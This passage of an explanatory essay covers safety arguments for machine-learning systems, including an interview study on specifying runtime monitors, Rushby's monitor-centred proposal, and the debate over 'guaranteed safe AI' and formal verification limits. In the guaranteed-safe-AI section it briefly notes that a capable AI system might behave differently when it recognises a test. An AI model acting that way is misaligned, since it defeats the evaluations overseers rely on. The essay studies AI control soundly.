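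Recording doubts this way is better than making a general statement about limitations because each doubt is tied to a claim and needs a decision. It would also have made the Nimrod's open hazards harder to ignore, since an unanswered doubt about fire would have been recorded directly against the conclusion. But the method depends on people who want to find doubts. A team that already believes its system is safe can record several easy defeaters, answer them all, and end up with a more impressive document. An outsider rewarded for finding mistakes would help more than additional paperwork.

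### What engineers say about specifying monitors

Engineers who build systems with machine learning have reported a more basic difficulty in deciding what the monitor should check. For *An Investigation of Challenges Encountered When Specifying Training Data and Runtime Monitors* (2023), Heyn, Knauss and colleagues interviewed ten people for 60 to 90 minutes each. Eight worked at five companies, in areas such as cars, telecommunications and industrial cameras, and two were academics who had worked in industry. Heyn and colleagues sorted the interviewees' statements into 17 challenges in six groups, and discussed the themes with 13 researchers, three of whom had also been interviewed.

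Five of the interviewees had trouble choosing measures for a monitor. Learned models often output a confidence score, but these interviewees did not know how the score related to correct behaviour, or which score would be high enough. Without knowing this, an engineer can't justify the threshold they set.

Four interviewees said they could see only a model's inputs and outputs, so they could not work out how it might fail. In one case the cause was commercial rather than technical, because the company had bought its model from a supplier that refused to reveal the details. Heyn and colleagues recommend avoiding such restrictive protection of intellectual property. A better contract could remove this obstacle, but it could not remove the limits on what a proof can cover.

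Computers in cars also have little spare processing power or memory for a monitor, and a slow monitor can make the system it protects miss its timing requirements. One interviewee said that passing detections through a "second opinion" reduced the share of real objects the system recognised. Dario and colleagues measured a similar loss in their runway experiment.

Five interviewees said their current safety standards gave too little guidance on machine learning. One pointed out that ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for cars, gives acceptable failure rates for hardware but not for software. Companies often responded by building a conventional monitor and basing the safety argument on it. Another interviewee objected that safety had "moved from the model to the monitor", when it should come from both.

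Rushby would deliberately move much of the burden of showing safety to the monitor. A learned model has training data instead of explicit requirements, so nobody can check it against a specification in the usual way. Rushby suggests writing the rules of safe flight or driving in a logical language and having simple, independent monitors enforce them. A car's monitor, for example, would only need to check that nothing was in the way, not find the lane.

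Rushby is too confident when he says such monitors "would surely have prevented" several fatal crashes, including the one in Tempe. The car in Tempe already had an independent braking system, but it was switched off, and so was Uber's own emergency braking. Rushby acknowledges that false alarms can be dangerous as well as annoying, and that his proposal needs practical investigation.

The interviewee's objection and Rushby's proposal conflict less than they seem to. A safety argument can depend mostly on a monitor if the monitor's rules cover the hazard and its sensors can detect it. If engineers can't say which measurement indicates danger, as half of those in the study could not, the argument also depends partly on the model, and they need evidence about its training.

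Ten interviews can't show how common any of these problems is. Contacts at the companies suggested whom to interview, and the interviewers asked about challenges, so the study was bound to find some. It also dates from before most companies used AI agents. But a single account from an experienced engineer is enough to show that a problem exists, and several of the problems reported would make it hard to write a precise condition that an operator could check.

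### Guaranteed safe AI

Fetzer's question has come up again in the debate over how to control advanced AI. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argue that developers should aim for quantitative guarantees of safety. Their approach has three parts: a mathematical model of the world that the AI system affects, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. The guarantee may be probabilistic, such as an upper limit on the chance of a harmful outcome.

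Their best argument is that tests are a poor basis for trusting a highly capable system. It will meet situations that no tester tried, and it might behave differently if it can recognise a test. A proof that holds for every action the system could choose doesn't depend on the system behaving well. Proofs are also usually much easier to check than to find, as Cohn noted in 1989 when she described a plan for laboratories to check one another's proofs by machine. People could therefore let an untrusted AI system write a long proof, provided they trusted the small program that checked it.

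Andrew Dickson gives the opposing case in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that developers can prove things about systems of symbols, but not about the physical world, for which they have only approximate models. Some of the most feared harms involve things that nobody can model in enough detail. Proving a new molecule harmless, for example, would require a model of the human body far beyond current biology. Even a good model would need accurate measurements of the starting conditions. Dickson also doubts that a customer could confirm that a proof applies to the machine in front of them. VIPER's separate design documents had the same problem.

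Dalrymple and colleagues don't need a perfect model, though. A proof can cover a range of possible worlds. For example, a proof about a car can cover every braking strength of 3 m/s² or more. The wider the range, the more cautious the system has to be, until it is too cautious to use. If a machine's physics is well understood, there may be a range wide enough to include reality and narrow enough to leave the machine useful. Nobody has a model of how readers will react to persuasive emails written by an assistant, so it isn't clear what the range would contain in that case.

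The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has backed the guaranteed approach with £59 million for a programme called Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as its first director. Its planned applications were bounded ones, such as managing an electricity grid, for which engineers already have detailed models. These exclude Dickson's hardest examples, so success would show that the method is practical for some valuable tasks but would not answer his doubts about biology or human behaviour.

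The bound on rule-breaking that Wan and colleagues published in September 2026 has much the form that Dalrymple and colleagues wanted. It also includes Dickson's objection, in the term η, which has to cover every way the model could be wrong about the world. The two sides could agree on the whole proof and still disagree about whether η is one in a million or one in ten, and only evidence from outside the proof could settle that.
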